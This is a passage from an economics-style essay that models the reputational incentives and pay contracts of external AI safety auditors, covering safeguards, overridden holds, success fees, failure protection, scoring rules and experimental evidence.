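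The way an auditor gets work might also make it act as if it were risk-averse. Suppose developers stop hiring an auditor whose reputation falls below 0.4. If the deployer's effort is 0.3, a failure leaves the auditor from the first example with a reputation of 0.47, so developers keep hiring it. If the effort is 0.9, a failure leaves it at 0.29, and each clearance has a 32.5% chance of putting it out of work. An auditor that depends on a few clients might then prefer a less severe test.

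The revised paper also does not establish a general rule that caution rises with reputation. It needs extra assumptions to get a single cutoff in reputation. Without them, an expert might give advice at low and high reputations but not in between, and a success could move her into the range where she stops. Outside evidence about her ability may not help the clients either. If outside reports on her are rare, the clients are still worse off when effort becomes easier, although informative reports that keep arriving eventually restore public learning.

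Lukyanov and Vlasova's 2025 recommendation to make the client's effort visible also looks doubtful if the expert is risk-averse. They argued that visibility would encourage advice, because outsiders could distinguish a bad idea from poor execution. Suppose effort is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. If outsiders can't see which, a failure leaves the expert's reputation at 0.42. If they can, a failure leaves it at 0.47 or 0.29, and the average after a failure is still 0.42. An expert with a convex value of reputation prefers effort to be visible, while a risk-averse one prefers it hidden. This model therefore doesn't imply that publishing how carefully a developer deployed a system would make auditors bolder, though doing so may be desirable for other reasons.

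### Safeguards against harm

Outsiders usually watch an AI release for harm, and much of the deployer's effort goes into preventing it. This changes the mechanism, so the calculations below adapt Lukyanov and Vlasova's model to that case and are not their own results.

Call a system sound if it would do no serious harm even without safeguards. Suppose again that 90% of the systems an able auditor clears are sound, against 60% for a less able one. Harm now requires both an unsound system and safeguards that fail to stop it. If the safeguards stop a share s of harms, a system cleared by an able auditor causes harm with probability 0.1(1 − s), and one cleared by a less able auditor with probability 0.4(1 − s). An auditor that started at 0.5 has a reputation after a harm of

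0.1(1 − s) / [0.1(1 − s) + 0.4(1 − s)] = 0.20

whatever the safeguards, because (1 − s) cancels out. After a release without harm, its reputation is

[1 − 0.1(1 − s)] / {[1 − 0.1(1 − s)] + [1 − 0.4(1 − s)]}

which falls from 0.60 with no safeguards to 0.52 when they stop 80% of harms.

| What the deployer does | Reputation after a bad outcome | Reputation after a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Puts in an effort of 0.3 (original model) | 0.47 | 0.60 |
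| Puts in an effort of 0.9 (original model) | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Uses no safeguards | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Uses safeguards that stop 80% of harms | 0.20 | 0.52 |

Better safeguards make harms rarer and give the auditor less credit when nothing goes wrong, but they don't make each harm more damaging to the auditor. A risk-averse auditor is better off overall, since safeguards that stop 80% of harms cut the variance of its reputation from 0.030 to 0.005. Safeguards also help a risk-neutral auditor that has private doubts. In the static benchmark, if the auditor clears the better half of the systems it sees, the wedge for a system with an even chance of being sound falls from 0.02 to 0.003.

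These figures are based on the assumption that the safeguards work equally well regardless of who cleared the system. That assumption fails if the auditor vouched for the safeguards too. SecureBio, for example, tested GPT-6.2 Astra both with and without its biological classifiers. If an auditor clears a model and its safeguards as a package, a jailbreak that defeats the safeguards also counts against the auditor.

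The auditor's exposure also depends on the number of deployers. Suppose ten companies run the same unsound model, each with safeguards that have an independent 80% chance of preventing serious harm. The chance that at least one company's safeguards fail is 89%, so the auditor is nearly as exposed as if there were no safeguards. In the 2025 version of the dynamic model, additional implementers make the expert bolder because a project succeeds if any one of them succeeds, whereas here serious harm occurs if any one company's safeguards fail.

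### When a trusted clearance weakens safeguards

In the original model, a trusted recommendation makes the client work harder, but when the effort goes into safeguards, it can make the client do less. The benefit of a safeguard depends on the chance that the system is unsound, and clearance from a trusted auditor lowers the deployer's estimate of that chance. With the same accuracies, a system cleared by an auditor with a reputation of 0.1 has a 37% chance of being unsound, compared with 13% at a reputation of 0.9.

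Suppose that stopping a share s of harms costs the deployer s²/2 and that a harm would cost it 2. The deployer does best to set s at twice the chance that the system is unsound. It then stops 74% of harms after a clearance from the less trusted auditor and 26% after one from the more trusted auditor. The probability of harm is about 9.6% in both cases. The deployer benefits from the more reliable advice because it spends less on safeguards, but the public is no safer.

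The offset is complete only because of the particular numbers used here. If the deployer lost only half as much from a harm, it would use weaker safeguards in both cases, and the probability of harm would be 23% with the less trusted auditor and 11% with the more trusted one. A deployer might also keep its safeguards fixed for legal or technical reasons, regardless of who did the audit. Still, if a clearance leads to weaker safeguards, the auditor should take that into account.

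An auditor that does so may look over-cautious when it isn't. Suppose the loss from a bad release is nine times the gain from a good one, so a release is worthwhile only if it has at least a 90% chance of going well, counting the effect of safeguards. If safeguards will stop 74% of harms after an obscure auditor's approval, the system needs only a 62% chance of being sound. If they will stop 26% after a trusted auditor's approval, it needs an 86% chance. The trusted auditor should therefore hold back some systems that the obscure one should clear, even if both have the same evidence and neither cares about its reputation. Evidence that trusted auditors hold back more systems wouldn't by itself show that reputation distorts their advice.

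An auditor could limit this problem by making its clearance conditional on specific safeguards. It could then clear a system that would be too dangerous without them, and if the deployer later removed them, outsiders would know that the auditor hadn't approved the change. This works only if somebody can check that the deployer kept the safeguards in place.

### When the original mechanism still applies

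The original mechanism returns when the deployer can spoil a sound system. It might ship a different version from the one the auditor tested, or connect the system to customer records that it didn't need. Let α be the chance that a sound system goes wrong because of such an error, and β the chance that an unsound system goes wrong. With the same accuracies and a starting reputation of 0.5, the auditor's reputation after a bad outcome is

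(0.9α + 0.1β) / (1.5α + 0.5β)

In the original model, an unsound project always fails, so β is 1 and α is 1 − e. In the pure safeguards case, a sound system never goes wrong, so α is 0 and the reputation is always 0.20. Between these cases, the damage to the auditor's reputation depends on the ratio of α to β, which determines how plausible it is that the auditor was right and the deployer made a mistake.

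Suppose safeguards stop 80% of harms from unsound systems, but 5% of sound systems go wrong through deployment errors. A bad outcome then leaves the auditor's reputation at 0.37. If the deployer cuts its errors to 1%, the same outcome leaves it at 0.25. If errors stay at 5% but safeguards stop 90% of harms, it is 0.44. More careful deployment makes it harder to attribute a bad outcome to deployment rather than to the audit, as in the 2025 version, while better safeguards make it easier.

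A good investigation after an incident would weaken this effect. If investigators can show that a deployment error caused the harm, outsiders have no reason to blame the auditor, however rare such errors are. If they trace the harm to a dangerous ability that the auditor missed, the deployer's general carelessness doesn't excuse the auditor. In the original model, outsiders see only success or failure, which fits a patient recovering from surgery better than a software incident with detailed logs.

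### Holds that the deployer overrides

The deployer also affects what outsiders learn when the auditor recommends a hold. According to a footnote in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, a small chance that the deployer takes the risky action after safe advice wouldn't affect the model's cutoff logic. The expert does still use a threshold, but the reputational wedge changes.

Overriding every hold removes the static benchmark's wedge of 0.02 at the efficient threshold. Suppose the deployer instead releases only a share r of held systems, without regard to their quality, and outsiders know about the hold and see the outcome. The auditor's expected reputation from holding a borderline system is then 0.50 − 0.02r, against 0.48 from clearing it, so the wedge is

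0.50 − 0.02r − 0.48 = 0.02(1 − r)

This result is not in the published models, and *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* explicitly excludes a client who can freely override the adviser. For other thresholds, it generalises to

K(z) = γρ(1 − ρ)(h − l)bz(1 − z) × [1 / (1 − b²z²) − r / (1 − b²(1 − z)²)]

where z is the share of systems the auditor holds and the other symbols are those of the static model. At z = 0.5 the two fractions inside the brackets differ only by the factor r. If the auditor clears nine systems in ten, a hold is the more revealing recommendation, and overriding about 80% of holds is enough to eliminate the wedge. More frequent overrides would then push the auditor toward clearance. If it clears only one system in ten, a fifth of the wedge remains even when the deployer overrides every hold. Since developers usually submit systems that they expect to release, the first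 case is probably closer to frontier AI.

A smaller wedge doesn't necessarily lower the auditor's threshold, though. If the deployer will release the system anyway, the recommendation also has less effect on the outcomes the auditor cares about, so the auditor's stake in the choice shrinks by the factor 1 − r. In the benchmark these changes nearly cancel out, and an adviser whose client overrides half of her holds still clears about 45% of projects, the same as before.

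Overrides do make it easier for other pressures to sway the auditor. Without overrides, an auditor with no stake in the outcome would clear everything if pleasing the developer were worth slightly more than 0.02 on the benchmark's scale. If the developer publicly overrides 80% of its holds, about 0.005 would be enough. Overrides therefore weaken the auditor's reputational reason to hold a system, and by then the auditor may also have learned that holds annoy the developer and achieve little.

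A developer with good evidence of its own might override mostly the mistaken holds. Suppose it releases half of the held systems that would go well but only a tenth of those that would go badly. When it respects a hold, outsiders take this as evidence that the auditor was right, so the auditor's reputation rises from 0.50 to 0.52 even though no one has seen whether the system would have caused harm. The expected reputation from holding a borderline system is then 0.492, and selective overrides reduce the wedge to 0.012.

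### Why obscure auditors may face more checks

The chance that a deployer overrides an auditor probably depends on the auditor's reputation. Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, model an expert whose advice affects how much her audience later learns about whether she was right. For example, a critic may pan a film by a little-known director, so that few people see it and nobody can dispute the review. In the model, when the audience thinks a good outcome is more likely, more people try the product or fund the project, and the public gets better information about it. An expert can therefore avoid being judged by recommending against a product or project, and she may do so even when her own evidence suggests it is good.

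A high reputation can make this worse, because people are more likely to heed a trusted expert's warning and so never find out whether it was right. Suppose people start out thinking that a system has a 45% chance of being sound, and that the auditor's reading is right 90% of the time if it is able and 60% if it isn't. If they think the auditor is 90% likely to be able, its warning lowers the system's chance of being sound to 11%. If they think it is only 10% likely to be able, the warning lowers that chance to 32%. A developer willing to release at 25% would heed the first auditor but override the second, and the release would then test the second auditor's warning. Camara and Dupuis call the resulting loss of credibility the "Guru Effect". For some starting beliefs, a less reputable expert can give believable advice when a highly reputed one can't.

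The formula for overridden holds gives a result in the same direction. If a developer overrode 60% of an obscure auditor's holds but only 10% of an eminent auditor's, and both auditors were otherwise like the one in the benchmark, their wedges would be 0.008 and 0.018 respectively. This comparison isolates the effect of overrides. Uncertainty about ability would usually be smaller for the eminent auditor, which would reduce its wedge.

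Camara and Dupuis's result applies when people already think the bad state is more likely. If they expect a release to go well, as they usually do for a system that a developer has prepared for launch, the familiar pressure to agree with expectations pushes the auditor to clear it. Their result is therefore most relevant to systems that have already raised serious doubts. It also suggests that giving outsiders other sources of information about the outcome would be a partial remedy. For AI, a rival's release of a similar system might show whether a warning was justified, but only to the extent that the systems and their safeguards are alike.

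### Problems the deployer finds after a clearance

A developer may also find a problem that the auditor missed and cancel the release. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* models this as an internal review that stops some bad projects that the adviser has cleared and never stops a good one. If outsiders learn that the review stopped a cleared project, they conclude the same thing about the adviser as they would after a failed launch, so the review prevents the damage but leaves the reputational wedge unchanged.

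OpenAI did something close to this kind of public review when it announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own researchers' concerns. If an outside auditor had publicly cleared the model, the delay could have hurt the auditor's reputation even though nobody was harmed.

If the developer keeps confidential why a launch didn't happen, outsiders can't tell whether the auditor or the developer stopped it. An auditor who missed a problem that the developer caught then shares the blame with every auditor who recommended a hold. In the benchmark at the efficient threshold, the wedge falls from 0.02 to about 0.004 when the developer's review catches a fifth of bad projects and disappears when it catches a quarter. If the confidential review caught more than that, clearing a project would be better for the auditor's reputation than holding it, because the developer would quietly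 catch many of the auditor's mistakes, while each hold would make outsiders suspect that the auditor had missed something.

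## Models of pay: success fees against failure protection

If concern for reputation makes an auditor too cautious, whoever pays the auditor can try to offset it by adding a reward when a cleared system does well or by reducing the auditor's loss when it does badly. Lukyanov and Vlasova proposed a success bonus in 2025. In the 2026 version of *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, written with Ziskelevich, they argue that the bonus is the more expensive way to get the same result and that the payer should instead protect the adviser after a failure.

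### The case for a success fee

The expert's threshold in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* was F / (S + F + B), with S and F her career gain from a success and loss from a failure, and B the bonus. A payer who wants a particular threshold p* can solve this for B:

B = F / p* − S − F

If S is 1 and F is 3, the threshold without a bonus is 0.75. To lower it to 0.5, the payer would have to offer a bonus of 3 / 0.5 − 1 − 3 = 2. Each bonus produces one threshold, and therefore one rate of risky recommendations, which is why Lukyanov and Vlasova describe the bonus as a single dial that the payer can turn to reach any target rate.

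A success fee can only lower an auditor's threshold. Raising it to 0.9 would require a bonus of −0.67, which is a fine for success, so a payer who finds an auditor too lax has to use something else.

To set the right bonus, the payer must know S and F, but these depend on the expert's future income, and even she may not know them precisely. If the payer offers a bonus of 2 because it believes F is 3, but F is actually 2, the threshold falls to 0.4. The right bonus also changes over a career. If the expert's reputation becomes twice as valuable to her, so that S is 2 and F is 6, the same bonus of 2 leaves her threshold at 0.6.

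A payer who targets a clearance rate, rather than a threshold, also needs to know how confidence is distributed across the systems the auditor will see. A clearance rate seems a poor target for AI. If developers submit worse systems next year, a good auditor should clear fewer of them, and a payer who raised the bonus to keep the rate constant would be paying the auditor to clear systems it should not.

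A bigger bonus can be relied on to produce more clearances only if the reputational stakes, S and F, stay fixed, but they shift with the threshold. In a numerical example by Lukyanov and Vlasova that allows for this, with normally distributed signals, a bonus of 0.160 for each success goes with a clearance rate of 20%, and a smaller bonus of 0.022 with a rate of 50%. Less able experts in the example have noisier signals, which cross a high threshold more often (about 30% of the time, against 20% for able experts). Giving a clearance at a high threshold is therefore a sign of low ability, and only a large bonus makes it worthwhile for the expert.

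### Why failure protection is cheaper

The argument for failure protection rests on the adviser being more confident, on average, in the projects she clears than in the one she is only just willing to clear. It holds even if she doesn't dislike risk.

Let c be the confidence threshold the payer wants for clearing a project. Let D be what an adviser whose confidence is exactly c would lose by clearing it, counting both her career and her own stake in the project. The payer has to compensate that adviser for D.

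- A success fee reaches her with probability c, so the fee must be D / c.
- A payment after failure reaches her with probability 1 − c, so it must be D / (1 − c).

The payer can't tell which clearances are marginal, so it has to offer the same terms on all of them. Let m be the average confidence of everything she clears. The expected cost for each clearance is

- mD / c with a success fee, and
- (1 − m)D / (1 − c) with failure protection.

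Since m is greater than c, the success fee costs more than D and failure protection costs less. Most of the success fee goes to projects she was sure about and would have cleared anyway, while failure protection goes mostly to the doubtful ones, because those are the ones that fail. A payment for holding would only make her more cautious, so the cheapest contract includes only failure protection.

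In the earlier benchmark, the efficient threshold is 0.5 and the reputational wedge at that threshold is 0.02, so either payment must be 0.04. The adviser clears half of all projects, and 62.5% of those succeed. The success fee is therefore due on 31.25% of all projects and costs an average of 0.0125 per project. Failure protection is due on 18.75% and costs an average of 0.0075.

In the model, compensating an adviser after a failure doesn't make failure attractive to her, because a payment that only offsets the reputational wedge is always smaller than the reputation she loses. In the benchmark, she loses 0.10 in reputation from a failure and receives 0.04 in compensation, so she would still rather have held the project. The compensation needn't be cash. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* suggests a guarantee of continued employment, a period in which a failure won't count against her,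 or a review that records whether the decision was defensible at the time. For an AI auditor, the natural version would be a multi-year contract that the developer can't cancel on the grounds that a reasonable clearance went wrong.

Lukyanov and his co-authors acknowledge that the basic idea has precedents. Meunier and Ponssard (2024), for example, found that a subsidy paid only to green projects that fail wastes less money on projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

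### How much correction is worth buying

A payer who bears the cost of these payments should always leave some over-caution in place. At the efficient threshold, the marginal project is worth nothing on average, so raising the threshold slightly loses almost no value. But it makes every payment smaller, because an adviser who is allowed to be slightly more cautious needs less incentive.

In the benchmark, the organisation gains or loses 10 on each project, and perfect advice would be worth 1.25 per project. The figures below follow from the model's formulas.

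| What the organisation does | Threshold | Expected payments | Value lost to caution | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays nothing extra | 0.525 | 0 | 0.0126 | 0.0126 |
| Corrects fully with a success fee | 0.500 | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.0125 |
| Uses the best success fee | 0.512 | 0.0059 | 0.0031 | 0.0090 |
| Corrects fully with failure protection | 0.500 | 0.0075 | 0 | 0.0075 |
| Uses the best failure protection | 0.508 | 0.0051 | 0.0012 | 0.0063 |

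A success fee that fully corrects the distortion costs the organisation practically as much as the distortion does. All the amounts are also small compared with 1.25. If the organisation stood to gain or lose less than about 2.8 on each project, instead of 10, its best policy would be to pay nothing and accept the caution. If it could use only success fees, that threshold would rise to about 4.4.

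This result describes what is best for the payer, though. Money that moves from a developer to an auditor isn't lost to society, so a regulator who cared only about which systems get released would still aim for the efficient threshold.

Organisations may also limit how much they will pay someone whose recommendation has just failed. The cheapest contract then uses failure protection up to the cap and makes up the rest with a success fee. If the cap in the benchmark is 0.01 and the organisation still wants a threshold of 0.5, it must add a success fee of 0.03, and the expected cost rises from 0.0075 to 0.01125. Because encouragement is now more expensive, the organisation should buy less of it and accept more caution. A ban on payments after failure raises its best threshold from 0.508 to 0.512.

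An internal review that stops some bad projects after the adviser has cleared them can replace some of the pay. It spares her her share of the loss and, if it is confidential, some of the damage to her reputation. At the best threshold for failure protection in the benchmark, a confidential review makes extra pay unnecessary if it catches about 5% of bad projects, while a public one has to catch about 7%.

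If a confidential review catches much more than 5%, the organisation has to pay the adviser to hold back, which can cost more than it would in an open review. Any payment made after a veto must also be kept secret. For an AI auditor, secret payments from the developer would be hard to reconcile with the reason for hiring an outsider.

Lukyanov and his co-authors also acknowledge that their model assumes the adviser already has the job and would keep it on her base salary alone, so any extra pay adds to the organisation's costs. If the organisation can cut her base salary by the amount she expects to receive in extra payments, the two schemes can cost the same. An auditor who negotiates a price for each AI model may well be in this position, and cost would then not be much of a reason to prefer failure protection.

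The model also leaves out hidden effort. The quality of the adviser's evidence doesn't depend on whether she works hard or cuts corners. This is a large omission if the model is applied to auditors, whose product is testing.

### Applying the results to AI auditors

Neither paper discusses AI auditors, so the calculations here are inferences from the models.

A success fee can easily be too large. In the benchmark, a fee of 0.04 fully corrects the adviser's over-caution. A fee of 0.2 lowers her threshold to about 0.42, and she clears about 67% of projects instead of the efficient 50%. The organisation then loses about 11% of the value of perfect advice, before counting the fee, compared with 1% when there is no fee. Any fee above about 0.083, roughly twice the right size, leads to worse decisions than no fee. Nobody has measured the career stakes of an AI auditor, so it would be hard to set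 the fee within a factor of two of the right size.

The payer may not want the right threshold either. In the benchmark, a payer who receives the whole gain but bears only a fifth of the loss wants a threshold of 0.2 / 1.2, or about 0.17, instead of the efficient 0.5. The adviser's confidence never falls below 0.25, so this payer wants the auditor to clear everything, and the public would then get no benefit from the audit. If the loss is nine times the gain, the efficient threshold is 0.9 and the same payer wants 0.64. Failure protection doesn't solve this, since the payer chooses its size too. A developer that pays for its own audits and doesn't bear the full loss from an accident shouldn't set either payment.

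Things look different again when harm is rare, as it usually is with AI releases. Take the auditor from the first section, whose clearances go well 95% of the time. Clearing a system with a 90% chance of going well lowered its expected reputation from 0.50 to about 0.48. Suppose the difference between being known as certainly able and certainly not is worth $10 million to the auditor. To make it willing to clear this system, the payer would need one of the following:

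| | Success fee | Failure protection |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the payment | $234,000 | $2.1 million |
| How often the auditor receives it after a clearance | 95% | 5% |
| Expected cost for each clearance | $222,000 | $105,000 |

The success fee is close to a plain fee for clearance. The auditor expects about $232,000 from clearing a system that has a 99% chance of going well and $211,000 from clearing one with a 90% chance, so nine tenths of the money rewards it for clearing a system, whichever one it is. The fee also depends on a deadline for deciding whether a release has gone well. If an attacker has used the model without being detected, or the harm takes two years to appear, the auditor will already have been paid for a success.

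Failure protection costs less than half as much on average, but the developer would have to pay the auditor $2.1 million just after a system the auditor approved had hurt people. A developer facing lawsuits and a hostile press seems very unlikely to do that willingly, and an auditor that doubted it would be paid would stay cautious. The rarer the failure, the larger the payment has to be for the same incentive. At a threshold of 0.99, each $10,000 of incentive requires a payment of $1 million, and at 0.999 it requires $10 million.

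The two payments also affect hidden effort differently. Suppose two more weeks of testing would cut the share of the auditor's clearances that fail from 6% to 4%. With no special payment, the extra testing is worth about $84,000 to the auditor's career. The success fee raises this to $89,000, while failure protection, the cheaper way to get a bolder recommendation, halves it to $42,000. A contract could withhold protection from careless audits, but someone would then have to judge how careful each audit was.

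A more basic difficulty is that Lukyanov and his co-authors assume the adviser has enough to gain personally from a success when they prove that the cheapest contract leads to the intended threshold. In the benchmark, this gain is 0.4 and has to exceed 0.3. An independent auditor with no equity or other stake doesn't meet the condition.

If the benchmark adviser has no stake, a success fee of 0.040 can still hold her at the efficient threshold, but at any fee above about 0.0417 she clears everything. As she clears more, outsiders learn less about her ability from each clearance, so the reputational wedge shrinks and no longer offsets the fee. Failure protection works even less well, because a payment of 0.040 supports the efficient threshold only if outsiders expect exactly that threshold. If they think she is slightly bolder, she clears everything, and if they think she is slightly more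 cautious, she clears about 19%. Real auditors have some stake and clients to keep, so jumps like these are unlikely in practice. But making auditors independent, which makes them credible, also removes the stake that makes the effects of these payments predictable.

### Older theory on contingent audit fees

Accounting researchers have written about contingent fees for financial auditors since at least 1990, when Dye, Balachandran and Magee published *Contingent Fees for Audit Firms*. Much of this work concerns the danger that the auditor doesn't look hard enough or tells the client what it wants to hear, rather than the danger of over-caution.

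Thoman (1990), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Optimal Audit Contracts*, modelled firms that hire auditors to certify their accounts because a good report lets them borrow more cheaply. The best contract almost always makes the fee depend on the report, but whether it pays more for a favorable or an unfavorable report depends on the circumstances. In some cases the fee serves to shift the cost of proving creditworthiness from low-risk firms to high-risk ones, not to motivate the auditor. Thoman also found circumstances in which audits can be informative only if the law requires a fixed fee instead of allowing contingent ones. The parties may therefore choose contingent fees even when a ban would serve them better.

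In *Is Auditor Moral Hazard the Only Reason to Ban Contingent Fees*, De and Sen (1997) argue that paying auditors more for favorable reports makes it harder for the market to tell good firms from bad ones, even apart from the temptation to approve bad accounts. This gives another reason to ban such fees, as most countries did at the time. If this carries over to AI, a success fee could make a clearance less informative even when every auditor is honest.

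Paying auditors for finding problems has had better support. Feess and Nell (1998), in *The Manager and the Auditor in a Double Moral Hazard Setting*, considered a manager who may carelessly make a false statement and an auditor who may fail to catch it. Investors lose money only if both happen, and nobody can observe how hard either of them worked. Splitting the liability between them makes both too careless, since each bears only part of the loss. Feess and Nell propose that the manager pay the auditor a fee when the auditor finds a false statement.

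Suppose investors lose $100 million if the auditor misses a false statement, and an auditor working as hard as it should would still miss 20% of them. The law makes the manager pay $20 million of any loss and the auditor $80 million, and the contract makes the manager pay the auditor $20 million for finding a false statement. The auditor is $100 million better off if it finds a false statement than if it misses one, which is what finding it is worth to investors. The manager pays $20 million for a false statement whether or not the auditor catches it. This equals the loss investors should expect from one, 20% of $100 million, so he takes the right amount of care too.

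In another version, the auditor is liable for the whole $100 million and gets $25 million for each discovery. Together these would make it work too hard, so it takes out insurance and bears only $75 million of a loss. The insurance is a kind of failure protection, but its purpose is to offset the reward for finding problems. For AI, Feess and Nell's fee would resemble a bounty that the developer pays for each serious flaw. The auditor in their model never raises a false alarm, but an AI auditor has wide discretion to call an ambiguous result a serious flaw, so a bounty could add to any existing over-caution.

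Mahieux (2022), in *Auditors' Incentives and Audit Quality*, assumes that lawsuits and reputation don't give auditors enough reason to work hard. Letting auditors sell other services to a client after they find misstatements can motivate them to look, but makes them less independent. Mahieux found that lifting the ban on contingent fees for unfavorable opinions, while banning the other services, could keep that motivation and make auditors more independent. Applying this to AI would first require deciding whether auditors' main failing is too little effort or too much caution, because too much caution would call for the opposite fee, one paid for favorable opinions.

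Legal liability is close to the reverse of failure protection. *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye, 1993) models people who rely on accounts as buying both information and a claim on the auditor's wealth if the audit proves substandard. Failure protection weakens that claim. Liability and failure protection can coexist if a court can distinguish a careless audit from a careful one that was unlucky, so that the auditor pays for carelessness but is protected from bad luck. Financial audits have detailed standards that help courts make this distinction.

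### Paying for accuracy

A success fee and a bounty each push the auditor in one direction, whereas a scoring rule pays for accuracy. The auditor states a probability that the release will go well, and its pay depends on how close that probability was to the outcome. With the best-known rule, which Brier introduced in 1950, the penalty is the square of the error.

Suppose the auditor receives $100,000 minus $100,000 times the squared error of its forecast, and believes a system has a 90% chance of going well. If it reports 90%, it expects to earn $91,000. If it reports 80%, it expects $90,000, and if it reports 95%, $90,750. It expects to earn the most by reporting what it believes, and the payer doesn't have to judge whether auditors are generally too cautious or too lax.

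The rule works only if somebody sees the outcome, and a hold prevents the outcome, so there is nothing to score. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that an ordinary scoring rule doesn't produce truthful reports when the decision-maker will see the result of only one option. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) attributes this failure to cases where the decision-maker always follows the advice, because the auditor's report then determines which outcomes anyone observes.

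Over-caution can return if the developer releases any system to which the auditor gives at least a 90% chance, and pays a flat fee for a hold. If the flat fee is $95,000, an auditor that believes a system has a 93% chance would expect only about $93,500 from reporting that figure. It earns more by understating its confidence and collecting the flat fee, so its real threshold is about 95%. If the flat fee is $85,000, the auditor earns more by overstating its confidence in some weaker systems to get them released, and its real threshold is about 83%. Only a flat fee of $91,000 gives the intended 90% threshold.

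The payment for a hold has to match what the auditor would expect to earn from clearing a system at the threshold. A simpler contract can achieve this without any forecasts. It might pay $180,000 for a hold, $200,000 for a clearance that goes well and nothing for one that fails. An auditor who is 90% confident that a clearance will go well expects $180,000 from either choice. If the auditor considers only the money, it will clear systems when its confidence is above 90% and hold them when it is below. Compared with holding, a clearance earns the auditor $20,000 more if it succeeds and $180,000 less if it fails, which is the same one-to-nine ratio as the public's gain and loss. *Beyond Self-Resolution* describes a general version, which scores a recommendation by the value of the recommended action to the decision-maker.

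This contract combines a success fee with a payment for holding. Without the payment for holding, an auditor that cared only about money would clear everything. The contract also can't overshoot as a pure success fee can, because it gives the auditor a small share of the public's gain and loss. In the benchmark, a larger share moves the threshold toward the efficient one without ever passing it. The payer doesn't have to know S and F, but it does have to know the ratio of G to L, on which nobody agrees.

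The money would also have to be large compared with the auditor's career stakes. For the auditor whose reputation is worth up to $10 million, career concerns alone give a threshold of 0.95 if the reputational gains and losses stay fixed. The $180,000 contract lowers it only to about 0.948. Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), devised scoring rules for experts with a direct interest in the decision. But to cancel out an interest, the payer has to know how big it is, which is the same information problem that the success fee has.

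Computer scientists have found ways to restore honest forecasting. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) explains the usual method: the decision-maker chooses partly at random and divides each score by the probability of the option it took. A developer could release at random one in a hundred of the systems it would otherwise hold back, and multiply the auditor's score on those by 100. The auditor would then have reason to be accurate about every system. But no responsible developer would release a system it believed to be dangerous just to score its auditor.

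It is more practical to forecast something that will be observed whether or not the model is released. An auditor could predict whether a separate team will defeat a model's safeguards within four weeks, and the developer could run that test before deciding on release. This would reward good judgement about safeguards, but someone else would have to judge how much harm a defeat would do.

Even where the outcome is visible, scoring rules work poorly for rare disasters. An auditor that believes the chance of a good outcome is 99% but reports 99.9% understates the risk tenfold, yet under the $100,000 rule above this costs it only about $8 on average. A logarithmic rule, which bases the penalty on the logarithm of the probability that the auditor gave to what happened, would raise that average loss to about $1,400 on the same scale. But a failure after a forecast of 99.9% would then cost the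 auditor about $690,000, which a small non-profit might be unable to pay.

The payer must also decide which outcomes to ask about. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a manager choosing between two options for a software project, who values exceeding the target at 10, meeting it at 9, a minor failure at 5 and a major failure at 0. The first option has a 70% chance of at least meeting the target and a 5% chance of a major failure. For the second, those chances are 75% and 20%. With all four probabilities, the manager can see that the first option has the higher expected value, 7.6 against 7.45. But if the manager asks only for the chance of success or failure, and treats the results within each group as equally likely, the second option appears better, at 7.75 against 7.4. An honest and accurate forecast then leads to the wrong choice. A success fee has the same weakness,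 because the contract has to specify what counts as a failure. If every listed failure cancels the fee, the auditor has no financial reason to worry more about the worst ones.

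## Experiments on advisers' caution and auditors' pay

Models differ in whether they predict that reputation makes an adviser more or less cautious, mostly because they make different assumptions about what outsiders see and how they react. Experiments can test some of those assumptions. Nobody appears to have tested the one that matters most for over-caution, which is that after a hold, no one can learn whether it was necessary. The evidence therefore concerns separate steps in the argument, and some of it is evidence against over-caution.

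### Shading advice to look able

In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) turned Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory into a laboratory game. Each ball in the game has a shell and a hidden core, both of which can be blue or orange. In an informative urn, the shell always matches the core. In an uninformative urn, the two colors are unrelated. One player, the reporter, gets a ball without knowing which urn it came from and reports a color. Another player, the evaluator, sees the report and the core and estimates the chance that the urn was informative. The reporter earns up to one euro a round, in proportion to that estimate, so having an informative urn represents ability.

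A reporter who sees a blue shell has to report blue, but one who sees an orange shell can report either color. In one version of the game, 6 of the 10 balls in each urn have blue cores, and a ball with an orange shell has a 67% chance of having an orange core. In the other version, 8 of the 10 cores are blue, and even a ball with an orange shell is more likely to have a blue core, so a reporter who wants to look able should report blue every time.

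The experiment involved 94 people in Milan, who each played 64 rounds. Once they had some experience, reporters chose to be honest 49% of the time with six blue cores and 37% with eight. The theory predicted the direction of this difference, but not how often people would misreport when honesty paid slightly better. About 41% of reporters mostly misreported in both versions, and 30% were mostly honest in both. Only 15% changed their behaviour between versions as the theory predicts.

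The evaluators did not account for this. Reporters misreported more often with eight blue cores than with six, so a blue report contained less information and evaluators should have given less weight to whether it turned out right, but they gave it more. With eight blue cores, evaluators who saw a wrong blue report put the chance of an informative urn at 30% on average, whereas someone who knew how reporters were behaving would have put it at 44%. With six, the figures were 35% and 40%. After a correct blue report, evaluators' estimates were about right.

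If outsiders overreact to an auditor's failures in the same way, models that use Bayes' rule understate the incentive for caution. In the static benchmark, a failed clearance lowers the adviser's reputation from 0.50 to 0.40. If outsiders lowered it to 0.30 instead, but gave the same credit for successes as in the benchmark, the reputational wedge at the efficient threshold would rise from 0.02 to 0.07. However, this extrapolates from a game with colored balls, and evaluators overreacted much less in one version of the game than in the other. The game could not produce this kind of over-caution itself, because evaluators saw the core whatever the reporter said.

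Meloso and her co-authors also replaced the evaluators with computers. When the computer was programmed to accept every report as true, the share of honest choices rose to about 66% with six blue cores but did not change with eight. When it was programmed to start uncertain and learn from experience, reporters behaved as they had with human evaluators. Trust therefore increased honesty only where a trusted reporter already did better by being honest. In Bocconi University's article on the study, Nunnari recommends judging experts by how accurate they prove rather than by what they advise. An AI auditor's clients can't do this when the auditor advises holding a release and the developer complies.

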